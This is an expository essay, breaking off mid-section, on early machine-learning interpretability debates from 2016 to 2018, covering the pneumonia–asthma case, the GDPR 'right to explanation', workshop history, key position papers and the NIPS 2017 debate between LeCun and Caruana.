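# The NIPS 2017 Interpretable Machine Learning Symposium and the early debates about interpretability, 2016–2018

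## Why did machine learning researchers start meeting about interpretability?

Interpretability, in machine learning, is the degree to which people can understand a model or its outputs. Researchers disagree on a more exact definition. Between 2016 and 2018 they argued about interpretability at a series of workshops, in two position papers and at a public debate in Long Beach, California, on 7 December 2017. The debate, on whether models need to be interpretable at all, was part of the Interpretable Machine Learning Symposium at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS, called NeurIPS since 2018). Two days earlier, at the same conference, Ali Rahimi of Google had called machine learning "alchemy", and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, had objected.

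Much of the interest in interpretability came from doubts about how researchers scored their models. A medical case from the 1990s had given a concrete reason for those doubts, and in 2016 a new European law seemed to make the issue a legal one as well.

### Held-out tests and black boxes

Most of the models under debate were built with supervised learning. A developer collects examples with known answers, such as the records of past patients and whether each one died. A training program then adjusts the numbers inside the model, a little at a time, until the model's outputs come close to the known answers. A large enough model can memorise its examples, so the developer holds some back from training and scores the finished model on those. This held-out test is easy to run, and it lets researchers compare methods that have nothing else in common.

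A good score is evidence that the model will do well on further examples of the same kind, but it doesn't show how the model reaches its answers. A deep neural network passes results through many layers of simple arithmetic units, and computing an output can involve millions of numbers to which nobody assigned a meaning. The network also forms its own intermediate features during training, which the organisers of a NIPS 2016 workshop described as typically unknown beforehand and hard to interpret. Such models are called "black boxes" because people cannot follow how they get from input to output. Researchers also applied the term to random forests and boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees.

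### The pneumonia case

In the mid-1990s, a project across several American institutions tried using machine learning to predict each pneumonia patient's probability of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project. Rich Caruana, by then at Microsoft Research, had worked on the original study. The project compared methods including logistic regression (a weighted sum of the patient's features), rule learning, nearest-neighbour methods, Bayesian methods and neural networks, according to Caruana's talk *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (2017).

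The neural networks scored highest on AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. On one dataset the networks reached 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. On another, of 14,199 patients, they led by only about 0.02. The team still judged the networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression.

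Their reason came from the rule learner, a less accurate method whose output anyone could read. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. This pattern was real in the records, even though doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia. According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) presents this more cautiously, as what the doctors thought had probably happened, and adds that people with asthma may notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help faster.

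A little probability shows why no held-out test could have caught the problem. The records give the death rate of asthmatics under the care they actually received:

P(death | asthma) = P(death | asthma, intensive care) × P(intensive care | asthma) + P(death | asthma, ordinary care) × P(ordinary care | asthma)

If nearly all asthmatics got intensive care, their overall death rate is close to the rate with that care, which is low. A hospital deciding whom to send home needs to know the death rate of asthmatics without that care, and the records contain almost no information about it. The test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients, and doctors had treated them the same way. A model that predicts lower risk for asthmatics therefore scores better on the test, but when used for triage, it recommends sending home some of the patients who most need a bed.

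The team could have repaired this fault in the networks, for instance by retraining without the asthmatic patients, but they decided against using the networks because of other faults they might not know about. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a hypothetical example. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, and no one would have noticed. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the error was in a single weight, which a person could find and change.

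The 2015 paper went back to the 14,199 patients with a newer kind of readable model. Of these patients 1,542, or 10.86%, had died. The authors trained on 9,847 records, with 46 features for each patient, and tested on the remaining 4,352. Their model, a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is the outcome, β₀ is a baseline, and g converts a probability into log odds, the score that the terms add up to. Each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of features. The pneumonia model had 56 such terms, and a doctor could look at every one. It scored 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression, 0.846 for random forests and 0.849 for a boosting method. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk. The researchers could delete that term or redraw it by hand, and they found two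 more terms, for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, that looked suspicious for the same reason but that no one had noticed in the 1990s.

The case became a stock example. Been Kim, a researcher at Google Brain, used it near the start of a tutorial at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017) published as *Interpretable Machine Learning*. It supports somewhat weaker conclusions than people have drawn from it. The team inferred, plausibly, that the networks had learned the asthma rule because simpler models had, but nobody looked inside the networks to check. The hospitals never used the networks, so no patient was harmed. The danger was exposed by a readable model trained on the same data as the black box, together with doctors who knew that the rule was wrong. That is a good argument for having some readable model of one's data.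 The further claim that the model in use must itself be readable rests on the faults that the rule learner missed.

On this dataset the readable model scored higher than every other method in the 2015 comparison, so the case also does not show that accuracy requires giving up clarity. Size is a more serious limit. The same paper describes a model of hospital readmission with more than 4,000 terms. It matched the boosting method almost exactly (0.7833 against 0.7835), but nobody can inspect 4,000 graphs carefully, and the paper instead shows the six largest terms for each of three patients.

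Caruana also concluded that whether the asthma rule is an error depends on how the model is used. An insurer forecasting deaths under existing care would want to keep the rule, but a hospital choosing whom to admit would want to remove it. Researchers cannot tell from a test score which of these uses a model is fit for.

### The "right to explanation"

The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016, which would apply from May 2018. That June, in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) told machine learning researchers that the law would "effectively create" a right for people to ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. The two Oxford researchers expected the law to cause large difficulties for industry, but saw an opportunity for computer scientists to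 design algorithms that made explanation possible. Newspapers, government bodies and other researchers soon repeated the claim about a right to explanation.

Legal scholars then read the text more closely. Article 22 of the regulation restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where it permits such decisions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the outcome. A right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in Recital 71. Recitals form the preamble to a European law and guide its interpretation but are not legally binding. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) concluded that there was no such right. They noted that an earlier draft had contained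 one and that the legislators appeared to have left it out on purpose.

Wachter and her co-authors did find a weaker right in Articles 13 to 15, which require organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. They called this a "right to be informed" and took it to cover how a system works in general. A lender, for example, would have to describe the kinds of data its credit scoring system uses and what the score is for, but would not have to tell an applicant how her own data had produced her score.

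Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, thought this far too narrow. They argued that the same three articles already amounted to a right to explanation, whatever it was called. In their view, information is meaningful only if a person without technical training can act on it, for example by working out whether she has a discrimination claim. They left the form of the explanation open because a fixed rule, such as a duty to list the main factors in a decision, might exclude neural networks that their makers could usefully explain in another way. They also accepted that if a technology cannot meet the requirement, it cannot lawfully be used where the requirement applies.

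Wachter and colleagues are right that no binding article of the GDPR names a right to an explanation of an individual decision, and Selbst and Powles do not claim otherwise. But a person who may contest a decision needs to know something about that decision, and a general description of the system will often not be enough. This left researchers without a clear specification, because a company might have to explain its model or a single output, and these call for different techniques.

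### The workshops

Both concerns were represented at the first ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning, in June 2016. Caruana was an invited speaker, and Goodman and Flaxman's paper was among the contributions. Been Kim, then at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, organised the workshop with Dmitry Malioutov and Kush Varshney of IBM. Adrian Weller of Cambridge joined them in 2017. The details below come from ICML's *All workshops at a glance* (2016), the *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2016), the 2017 and 2018 proceedings, and the 2018 workshop's web page, *Location and Registration*.

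| Date and place | Organisers (for 2018, editors of the proceedings) | Invited speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 23 June 2016, New York | Kim, Malioutov, Varshney | Susan Athey, Rich Caruana, Jacob Feldman, Percy Liang, Hanna Wallach |
| 10 August 2017, Sydney | Kim, Malioutov, Varshney, Weller | Tony Jebara, Pang Wei Koh, David Sontag |
| 14 July 2018, Stockholm | Kim, Varshney, Weller | Cynthia Rudin, Barbara Engelhardt, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg |

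The organisers' stated aim in 2016 was to bring together people who built interpretable models and people who tried to interpret black boxes after training. They were optimistic because they thought the advances in optimisation and statistical inference that had made black boxes possible could also help with interpretable models. For ICML's 2017 *Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)*, they added the practical argument that doctors, judges and executives increasingly relied on predictive models for serious decisions, and that high accuracy from a black box gave them "little comfort".

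The contributed papers took several approaches. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016) proposed explaining a model without examining its internal workings. One way is to train a simple, readable model to imitate the original model's predictions. Another is to alter an input slightly and observe how the output changes. With the pneumonia network, a researcher could have switched the asthma entry from "no" to "yes" in a few hundred records and seen the predicted risk fall. These methods work on any model, including one whose owner will not reveal its workings, but an imitation can differ from the original, and altering inputs tests only the changes somebody thinks to make.

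Other researchers built readability into the model itself. In Stockholm, Yongxin Yang, Irene Garcia Morillo and Timothy Hospedales presented "Deep Neural Decision Trees", which combined neural networks with a branching yes-or-no structure that people can trace by hand. Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach studied whether telling people a model's accuracy changes how much they trust it. Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), a sceptical contribution to the first workshop, examined what "interpretability" meant.

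By 2018 some of the attention had moved from producing explanations to checking them. David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola spoke on the robustness of interpretability methods, and Sara Hooker, Dumitru Erhan, Pieter-Jan Kindermans and Kim spoke on how to evaluate estimates of which features matter to a network. The proceedings had also grown, from nine papers in 2017 to seventeen. In 2019 the fourth edition merged with a workshop on interactive data analysis (ICML, *Human In the Loop Learning (HILL)*, 2019), and a fifth took place in July 2020. ICML's announcement for the fifth still described it as "a very exciting time" to study the subject and repeated the reason given in 2016 nearly word for word.

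NIPS had its own meetings, including "Interpretable Machine Learning for Complex Systems", which Andrew Wilson, Been Kim and William Herlands ran in Barcelona on 9 December 2016. Caruana presented the pneumonia work again there. These organisers put more weight on discovery than on safety. Their example in the NIPS programme was a model that forecasts crime. Researchers might find out what drives crime by interpreting what the model has learned, and governments might then make better policy.

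A year later, NIPS 2017 hosted both the symposium and a workshop called "Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning – Now what?". In *Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning* (NeurIPS, 2017), the workshop's organisers wrote that they wanted assurance that a network used for diagnosis or driving relied on the right features of its input, because a network that relies on the wrong ones may fail when conditions change. They added that researchers had plenty of techniques but lacked theoretical foundations and had not yet properly shown that the techniques were useful in practice.

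## Could researchers say what interpretability meant and how to measure it?

Early papers on interpretability seldom defined the word, and two position papers tried to correct this. Zachary Lipton, then at the University of California, San Diego, revised his 2016 workshop paper, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, in 2017 and published the final version in ACM Queue in 2018. Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard and Been Kim published theirs in 2017. Both papers trace the demand for interpretability to goals missing from the model's objective, but they give researchers different advice.

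### Lipton's motives and meanings

Computing a standard test score takes only the model's predictions and the correct answers. Lipton reasoned that if people who already have a good score still ask for an interpretation, they must want something the score doesn't measure, usually something hard to write as a formula. An employer who uses a model for hiring wants productive staff and an ethical, legal process, but nobody knows how to write a function that measures ethics. With such a function, the developer could solve the problem by adding it to the training objective.

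The final version lists five motives. The first is trust, which can mean several things. If it means confidence that the model is accurate, a test is enough and interpretability adds nothing. It may only mean feeling at ease with a model, or it may mean being willing to hand over control, in which case it matters which examples the model gets wrong. People lose nothing by relying on a model that errs only where they also err, but one that fails on cases they find easy may always need a supervisor.

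A second motive is causality. Researchers hope that the associations in a model, such as the one between thalidomide and birth defects, will suggest causes they can test by experiment. The third is transferability, or whether a model will keep working when conditions change. Lipton cited the pneumonia model and credit scores, since borrowers can improve their debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits and spending as before, even if they are no better able to repay. The fourth, informativeness, covers models that help people make decisions, for instance by showing a doctor similar past patients. The last is fairness, because a model that predicts reoffending accurately may still discriminate by race. In the 2017 revision, Lipton also remarked that hardly any published work on interpretability dealt with contesting a decision, as the GDPR lets people do.

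One technique will rarely serve all five. A list of similar patients may help a doctor with a diagnosis without showing whether the model would work in another hospital.

Lipton sorted the techniques into two groups. The first aims at transparency, meaning an understanding of how the model works, and it has three levels:

- **Simulatability** applies to the whole model. A person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Most people could do this for a linear model with 20 weights, and nobody could for one with thousands. A large decision tree is a mixed case, because the whole tree may be too big to take in while the path for any single input is short.
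- **Decomposability** applies to the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that somebody can put into words, such as "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A model with anonymous or heavily processed inputs fails this test however small it is.
- **Algorithmic transparency** applies to training. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will arrive at a single solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. Nobody could promise in advance that training a deep network would work on a new problem.

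The second group is post-hoc explanations, which give people information about a trained model without necessarily describing how it works. Lipton described four kinds. Text explanations come from a second model that puts the first one's choices into words. In one project, the second model learned from human players' comments on a game, so its explanations could sound right but misdescribe how the playing program chose its moves. Visualisations show what a network has learned. When researchers altered images to activate chosen units of one network more strongly, dog faces appeared all over the images, probably because the training data contained so many animals. Local explanations deal with one input at a time. The best known is the saliency map, which highlights the pixels whose change would most affect the output, though moving a single pixel can produce a very different map. Explanation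 by example shows the stored cases closest to the new one in the network's internal representation.

Lipton pointed out that human decision-makers are interpretable only in the post-hoc sense. People sometimes call them interpretable because they can give reasons, but nobody can follow the workings of a brain at any of the three levels. The reasons are also unreliable. Journalists and social scientists had shown that universities sometimes credited admissions decisions to "leadership" or "originality" when these words disguised racial discrimination. A developer who tunes explanations until users like them may, deliberately or not, produce similarly plausible but misleading ones. The 2018 version added that the literature had "dodged the issue of correctness", sometimes by just asking people which explanation they preferred.

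### Are linear models easier to understand?

Lipton argued that whether linear models are more interpretable than deep networks depends on the meaning chosen, although many researchers took it for granted that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. Linear models have greater algorithmic transparency. But a linear model with thousands of weights is not simulatable, and to approach a deep network's accuracy it often needs heavily engineered inputs, which make it less decomposable. Deep networks tend to work on raw inputs that people recognise, such as words or pixels.

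Even a small linear model with plain inputs can mislead. Lipton mentioned that the weight on flu vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes features such as old age. He gave no figures, so the numbers below are invented.

| | Vaccinated | Of whom caught flu | Unvaccinated | Of whom caught flu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old people | 800 | 160 (20%) | 200 | 60 (30%) |
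| Young people | 200 | 8 (4%) | 800 | 48 (6%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 168 (16.8%) | 1,000 | 108 (10.8%) |

Vaccinated people caught less flu than unvaccinated people in each age group but more in the whole population, because old people were more likely both to have had the vaccine and to fall ill. A linear model fitted by least squares with vaccination as its only feature gives vaccination a weight of +6 percentage points. Adding age as a feature changes that weight to −6, the average of the gaps among the old (−10) and the young (−2), which count equally here.

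Both models are fully readable and describe the data correctly. Yet anyone who took the first weight as the vaccine's effect would conclude that the vaccine causes flu. A deep network trained without age would be no better, so the example doesn't favour networks. It does show that a weight can't be interpreted on its own, because its meaning depends on which other features the model contains. Judging that requires some knowledge of flu.

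Lipton advised that any claim of interpretability "should fix a specific definition". Researchers who claim transparency can show it directly, but those who offer post-hoc explanations should state what the explanations are for and produce evidence that they achieve it. He also warned against giving up accuracy too readily, since a simpler model that doctors trust today could hold back better health care later.

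### Doshi-Velez and Kim's experiments

In *Why Interpretability*, at the NIPS workshop in Barcelona in December 2016, Doshi-Velez compared the wish for interpretability to a wish for "good predictions". The wish is reasonable, but researchers had long since broken good predictions down into measurable things such as average test performance or sensitivity, and she thought they should do the same for interpretability. Two months later, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) released *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, later retitled *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*.

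They defined interpretability, in deliberately loose terms, as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human", and conceded that a formal definition of explanation remained elusive. They were more exact about when people need explanations. The need comes from incompleteness, meaning that the developer's formalisation of the problem leaves out part of the goal.

They distinguished this incompleteness from uncertainty. A system that combines several sensor readings may be unsure where a missile is, but engineers can calculate how large the error is likely to be and reason about it. Incompleteness leaves an error of unknown size, and Kim and Doshi-Velez wrote in the slides for their ICML tutorial that "More data or more clever algorithm won't help." A clinical system, for example, might control cholesterol very well in theory while taking no account of whether patients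 will keep to the treatment. Nobody can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail, and a scientist cannot specify in advance the discovery she hopes to make.

Some systems therefore need no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim gave the examples of ad servers, postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. Either mistakes do little harm, or people have studied the problem and tested the system in practice so thoroughly that they trust it despite its imperfections. The tutorial added systems whose users might exploit an explanation to cheat. Researchers can also avoid the need for an explanation by formalising a goal, as they had for some versions of privacy and fairness, and testing for it directly.

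For the remaining cases the paper proposes three levels of evaluation.

| Level | Who does what | Example experiment | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts do the real task or a shortened version | Doctors diagnose patients with the help of the explanations, and researchers score the diagnoses | The research claims to help in a particular application |
| Human-grounded | Lay people do a simplified task | Participants see an explanation and an input, and predict the model's output | The question is a general one about explanations, or experts are hard to recruit |
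| Functionally-grounded | Nobody takes part; a proxy stands in for people | Researchers show that their method yields models with fewer features than rival methods do | Earlier experiments with people support the proxy, the method is still immature, or a human experiment would be unethical |

For the first level they suggested a demanding comparison with how much explanations written by people help other people do the same task. For the second they offered other designs as well, in which participants choose the better of two explanations or work out what would have to change in an input for the model to give a different output. These designs do not protect equally well against Lipton's plausible but misleading explanation. Participants could easily choose it as the better of two, but it would do worse if they had to predict the model's output from it, because a false account of the model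 leads to false predictions.

The third level is by far the cheapest, but it depends entirely on the proxy. Counting a model's features is easy, but the count is useful only if researchers have shown that people understand a model better when it has fewer features. It is also unclear how to compare a model that uses ten features with one that uses ten prototypes (typical cases), since a prototype contains far more information than a feature.

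To connect the levels, Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a large matrix. Each row is a real task and each column a method, and each cell records how well that method helped people with that task. One cell might show how far a decision tree fewer than four levels deep helped doctors to identify pneumonia patients under 30. A standard technique called matrix factorisation then looks for a few hidden factors that account for the scores:

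mᵢⱼ ≈ uᵢ₁vⱼ₁ + uᵢ₂vⱼ₂ + … + uᵢₖvⱼₖ

Here mᵢⱼ is the score of method j on task i, the u's describe what the task requires, the v's describe what the method provides, and k is the number of factors. With 50 tasks, 20 methods and three factors, 210 numbers would summarise 1,000 scores. Researchers could then try a new method on a handful of tasks, estimate its three numbers and predict its scores on the rest.

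Doshi-Velez and Kim guessed at what the factors would be. Tasks might differ in whether the user wants general patterns or the reason for one decision, how much time the user has, and how expert the user is. Methods might differ in the number and kind of "cognitive chunks" that make up an explanation. Cheaper experiments with lay people could test these guesses first. They admitted that the matrix itself would be expensive, because every cell requires a study in a real application, and called for shared collections of tasks with experts available to judge the results.

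Kim presented these ideas in the 2017 tutorial, which began with an audience exercise. The slides showed an input (ICML, 2017, Australia, kangaroo, sunny) and a decision tree, and people had to follow the tree to find out whether to clap, stomp or raise a hand. The first tree for this input had three questions. The last had more than twenty, and Kim then asked whether anyone could explain its overall logic. The exercise was an informal version of the prediction experiment, and it illustrated Lipton's point that a supposedly readable type of model stops being readable when it grows. Kim concluded that interpretability means "knowing enough for your downstream tasks" and does not require understanding every part of a model.

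Another exercise, borrowed from work on attributing a network's output to its inputs, showed that even when everyone can see the whole model, the question of how much each input mattered can have no single answer until someone picks a rule. A total is the product of three quantities. When they rise from 4, 1 and 3 to 5, 2 and 4, the total rises from 12 to 40, an increase of 28. Changing each quantity alone adds 3, 12 and 4, which makes 19. The other 9 comes from the quantities rising together, and arithmetic alone doesn't determine how to divide it among them.

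Lipton's remedy for this kind of ambiguity was for authors to state their definition. Any author can do this at once with little effort, but two papers with different definitions may both be right and still not help a reader choose between their methods. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted experiments to show which differences matter to people. This would make methods comparable, but it would take a great many experiments. The two proposals are fairly compatible, since an experiment has to measure something definite. They conflict when an explanation improves doctors' diagnoses but misdescribes the model. Such an explanation would pass an application-grounded test, and Lipton could accept it as informative, but he would not accept a claim that it showed how the model works.

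### Did researchers follow the advice?

Most papers still do not test explanations on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, a common name for this research. Only 253 mentioned anything like a user test in the title or abstract. The team read those and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had run a study with people.

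That figure is surely too low, because the search would have missed any paper that reports a user study only in its main text. An earlier survey of 300 conference papers, which Suh and colleagues cite, had found user tests in one in five. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer 20 questions about each of 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. About 11% of the papers claimed a user study. The language model agreed with the researchers on 88% of a sample of 25 answers, so the percentage is approximate, but it hardly varied among the three conferences. At a computer vision conference and a language processing conference in 2025, it was about 19%. A fair estimate for the main conferences is between a tenth and a fifth.

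The existing studies are often weak. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report how many people took part and several relied on two or three experts. In many, researchers asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable. Lipton had complained about this appeal to preference.

Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted tests without people where earlier experiments had validated the proxy, so a low count does not by itself prove that researchers ignored them. But Moshkovitz and colleagues found that researchers usually improved their scores on a measure without checking that it predicted any benefit to users. They also surveyed 34 people, mostly academics, who had used explanation methods. About three quarters said the methods had helped significantly or moderately, yet 44% had not known how to check the quality of an explanation. Of the 617 papers, 11% claimed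 to contain a formal definition, while 77% offered a new method as their main contribution. Lipton had asked only for a specific definition, which need not be mathematical, so the 11% probably understates how many papers met his request.

Researchers have paid more attention to faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation matches what the model does. In the same survey, 56% of papers claimed to test it. But the available tests measure different things, and a method can pass one and fail another.

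Deep learning advanced through trial and error long before anyone had a theory of it, so one reply is that none of this matters much yet. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning had accuracy scores to show which ideas worked, and explanation research has no equivalent. This seems right, and is close to what Doshi-Velez argued in Barcelona. The shared collection of test tasks that she and Kim called for is still on the 2026 paper's list of open problems.

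### The same questions inside language models

Much of the newer work is in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to identify the computations inside a network, now usually a language model. They have run into the same difficulties. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that there is no standard way to evaluate findings. Researchers judge one tool by how accurately it reconstructs a network's internal activity, another by whether the parts it picks out can reproduce a behaviour, and a third by how far it changes the output, although they use all three to steer models. Barez, Wu and colleagues also warn that current practice rewards persuasive explanations rather than faithful ones.

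Barez and colleagues propose five things to measure: whether an explanation credits the right components, how much of the behaviour it covers, whether it survives changes such as a new random seed, whether the components really cause the behaviour, and whether people can use it. One of their measures for the last is

utility = P(correct prediction | explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

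where people predict what the model will do on new inputs. This is Doshi-Velez and Kim's prediction experiment with a comparison group added. The survey concedes that such studies are slow and expensive, the same obstacle as in 2017.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) assesses four common families of methods by different criteria: whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict what a model will do. None met all three, and explanations based on a network's attention weights, the numbers that set how much it draws on each part of its input, met none.

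Lipton's fear of plausible but wrong explanations has since had some support. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. For the 2025 paper, researchers ran 300 film-review sentences through a language network with random weights, which had learned nothing. A small classifier trained on the network's internal activity could still tell positive from negative reviews better than chance. A researcher who saw only that result might have concluded that the network represents sentiment. Running the same analysis on a randomised copy of a network guards against this particular mistake and takes little extra work.

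It does not help with a harder problem that the paper describes, which is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well. How serious this is depends on what counts as an explanation. Some researchers are looking for the one true algorithm inside the network, so for them the work is unfinished until only one explanation fits. The paper agrees with those who treat an explanation as a simplified model of the network, judged by how well it answers a chosen set of questions. Researchers who take this view can accept several explanations, but they have to say in advance which questions they want answered.

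## What was argued at the NIPS 2017 symposium, and who was right?

Some prominent researchers doubted that models needed to be interpretable at all. These doubts were public by 2015, when NIPS held a symposium on the social effects of machine learning. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (2015), Percy Liang argued there that researchers need transparency to explain to the rest of the world what their systems do. LeCun pointed out that systems assumed to be transparent, such as decision trees, aren't necessarily transparent. Cynthia Dwork wanted a clearer definition before anyone drew conclusions. In 2017, in Long Beach, LeCun argued against the need for interpretability in a formal debate.

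### The programme

The Interpretable Machine Learning Symposium ran from 2 p.m. to 9:30 p.m., with breaks, alongside three other symposia. The conference book of NIPS (2017) lists five organisers: Andrew Gordon Wilson of Cornell, Jason Yosinski of Uber AI Labs, Patrice Simard and Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research, and William Herlands of Carnegie Mellon. Another symposium, in a neighbouring hall, was about metalearning, the automatic design of learning systems. Its organisers wrote that learning systems had grown complex "often beyond the human ability to comprehend them", and that the more complex ones were often more powerful.

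Wilson and his colleagues wanted to bring together people working on causality, safety, social science and human-computer interaction. The symposium's web page repeats the crime forecasting example from the Barcelona workshop and adds one about self-driving cars, whose "rare but costly mistakes" the organisers thought engineers had to understand. They invited papers for or against interpretability.

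The invited speakers on the NeurIPS programme included Bernhard Schölkopf and Jerry Zhu. Jenn Wortman Vaughan of Microsoft spoke about interpretability from the user's point of view, and Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind spoke about its importance in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. *Model Interpretability* (2019), a seminar's reading list, links to both talks. Caruana also chaired the panel recorded in NIPS's *Panel discussion with Hanna Wallach, Kiri Wagstaff, Suchi Saria, Bolei Zhou* (2017), which included Zachary Lipton as well.

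The symposium's proceedings list 25 papers. Most present a method or apply one to subjects such as the retina, plant stress, Amazon's catalogue and the manufacture of drilled holes. A few address the questions that Lipton, Doshi-Velez and Kim had raised.

*The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (Lipton, 2017) takes its title from a line Lipton wrote for a typical advocate of interpretability, who reports that doctors refuse a diagnosis from a neural network without an explanation. Lipton thought the discomfort was justified but a poor foundation for a field, because hardly anyone had asked the doctors what they wanted. Some demands are also impossible to meet. If a borrower insists that whoever decides on her loan must understand what a loan is, no explanation technique can help, because no supervised model understands that. Researchers also blamed neural networks for faults that all supervised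 learning shares, such as the inability to tell an essential correlation from a spurious one, which linear models have too.

Lipton contrasted interpretability with sorting ripe fruit from unripe. An engineer can build a fruit classifier without studying the fruit trade, because the engineer and the trade agree on the task. In interpretability, he argued, nobody had agreed on the task, yet machine learning researchers were still working apart from the people they claimed to serve. As evidence, he cited their treatment of the GDPR, which they knew mostly through Goodman and Flaxman's paper.

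Bernease Herman's *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* describes a risk in the experiments Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed. Herman distinguished descriptive explanations, meant to represent the model faithfully, from persuasive ones, adapted to what users like or find easy to absorb. If researchers choose methods by how well people respond, they may select for persuasion and build people's biases into the explanations. Herman later added a note expressing dissatisfaction with the paper's writing, but the distinction is useful and anticipates the later concern with faithfulness.

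Fabian Offert made a related point about images in *"I know it when I see it"*. To show what a network has learned, a researcher must reduce a very high-dimensional space to an image, then add constraints (regularisation) so that the image looks natural instead of like noise. Both steps are interpretations made before the viewer sees anything. Offert advised against using any single image to represent a network's internal state.

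*Distill-and-Compare*, by Sarah Tan, Caruana, Giles Hooker and Yin Lou, describes a way to audit a secret scoring system. The auditor needs only a set of people with their scores and later outcomes. She trains one readable model to imitate the scores and another of the same type to predict the outcomes, then compares the two feature by feature. Where the models differ on a feature, the scoring system treats it differently from what the outcomes justify. The team tried this on four public datasets, including one on COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. They also devised a statistical test for missing features, which suggested that the COMPAS data lacked at least one feature used in the score.

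Comparing models this way would not have revealed the problem with the pneumonia network, because the imitation and the outcome model would both have shown asthma lowering the risk. A doctor reading either model would still have spotted the problem.

### The debate

In the symposium's debate, Caruana and Simard, two of the organisers, argued that interpretability is necessary for machine learning, and LeCun argued that it isn't. NIPS's *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017) lists only these three and no moderator, but there were four men on the stage. The fourth, LeCun's partner, was probably Kilian Weinberger of Cornell.

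*My NIPS write up*, an account of the conference by the data scientist datapythonista, links to a recording of the debate and describes the audience's excitement at seeing "celebrities" on stage. The summary below relies on second-hand reports by people who followed the debate, so the wording is not the speakers' own.

LeCun argued that testing is what matters in the end. People took aspirin for decades before researchers explained in the 1970s how it worked. Doctors prescribe a drug because it has passed trials, and LeCun saw no reason to ask more of a model. Given the choice, he preferred good predictions to good interpretability. He made a similar argument that week in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, where he wrote that engineering has almost always come before theory.

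Caruana answered with the asthma case and argued that people find such faults only if they can read the model. LeCun conceded only that one has to test carefully.

A Twitter summary of the debate made it seem that LeCun thought drug developers simply try things and hope that not too many people die. A statistician who had read it objected that trial designers plan for deaths and side effects, and stop a trial when there are too many. A reader then pointed out that LeCun had described trials in stages, starting with animals, and had mentioned stopping them early. The statistician accepted that a short quotation had been a poor basis for criticism, but kept the main complaint that predictive AI had shown little of the design or ethics of medical trials.

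Given that complaint, anyone who accepts LeCun's comparison with aspirin should want hospitals to try a triage model on a few closely watched patients before relying on it. In 2017 the usual evidence for a model was a held-out test, which resembles a study of old patient files more than a clinical trial.

Another argument against interpretability at the time was that people can't really explain their decisions, and we trust them anyway. Lipton replied that every speaker at the conference could explain why they had submitted a paper and how they had expected this to lead to a trip to California. He doubted that anyone who made this argument never asked other people for reasons. He granted that people lie and leave things out. But their explanations draw on knowledge of how the world works, which a linear model lacks even when every weight is visible.

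### Would a trial have caught the asthma error?

If a hospital had run a trial in which the network decided whom to admit, the network would have sent some asthmatics home, and the researchers could have counted how many died. So LeCun's method works in principle where the held-out test fails. Whether it works in practice depends on the numbers. Those below are invented, except for the overall death rate of about 11%, which matches the pneumonia records.

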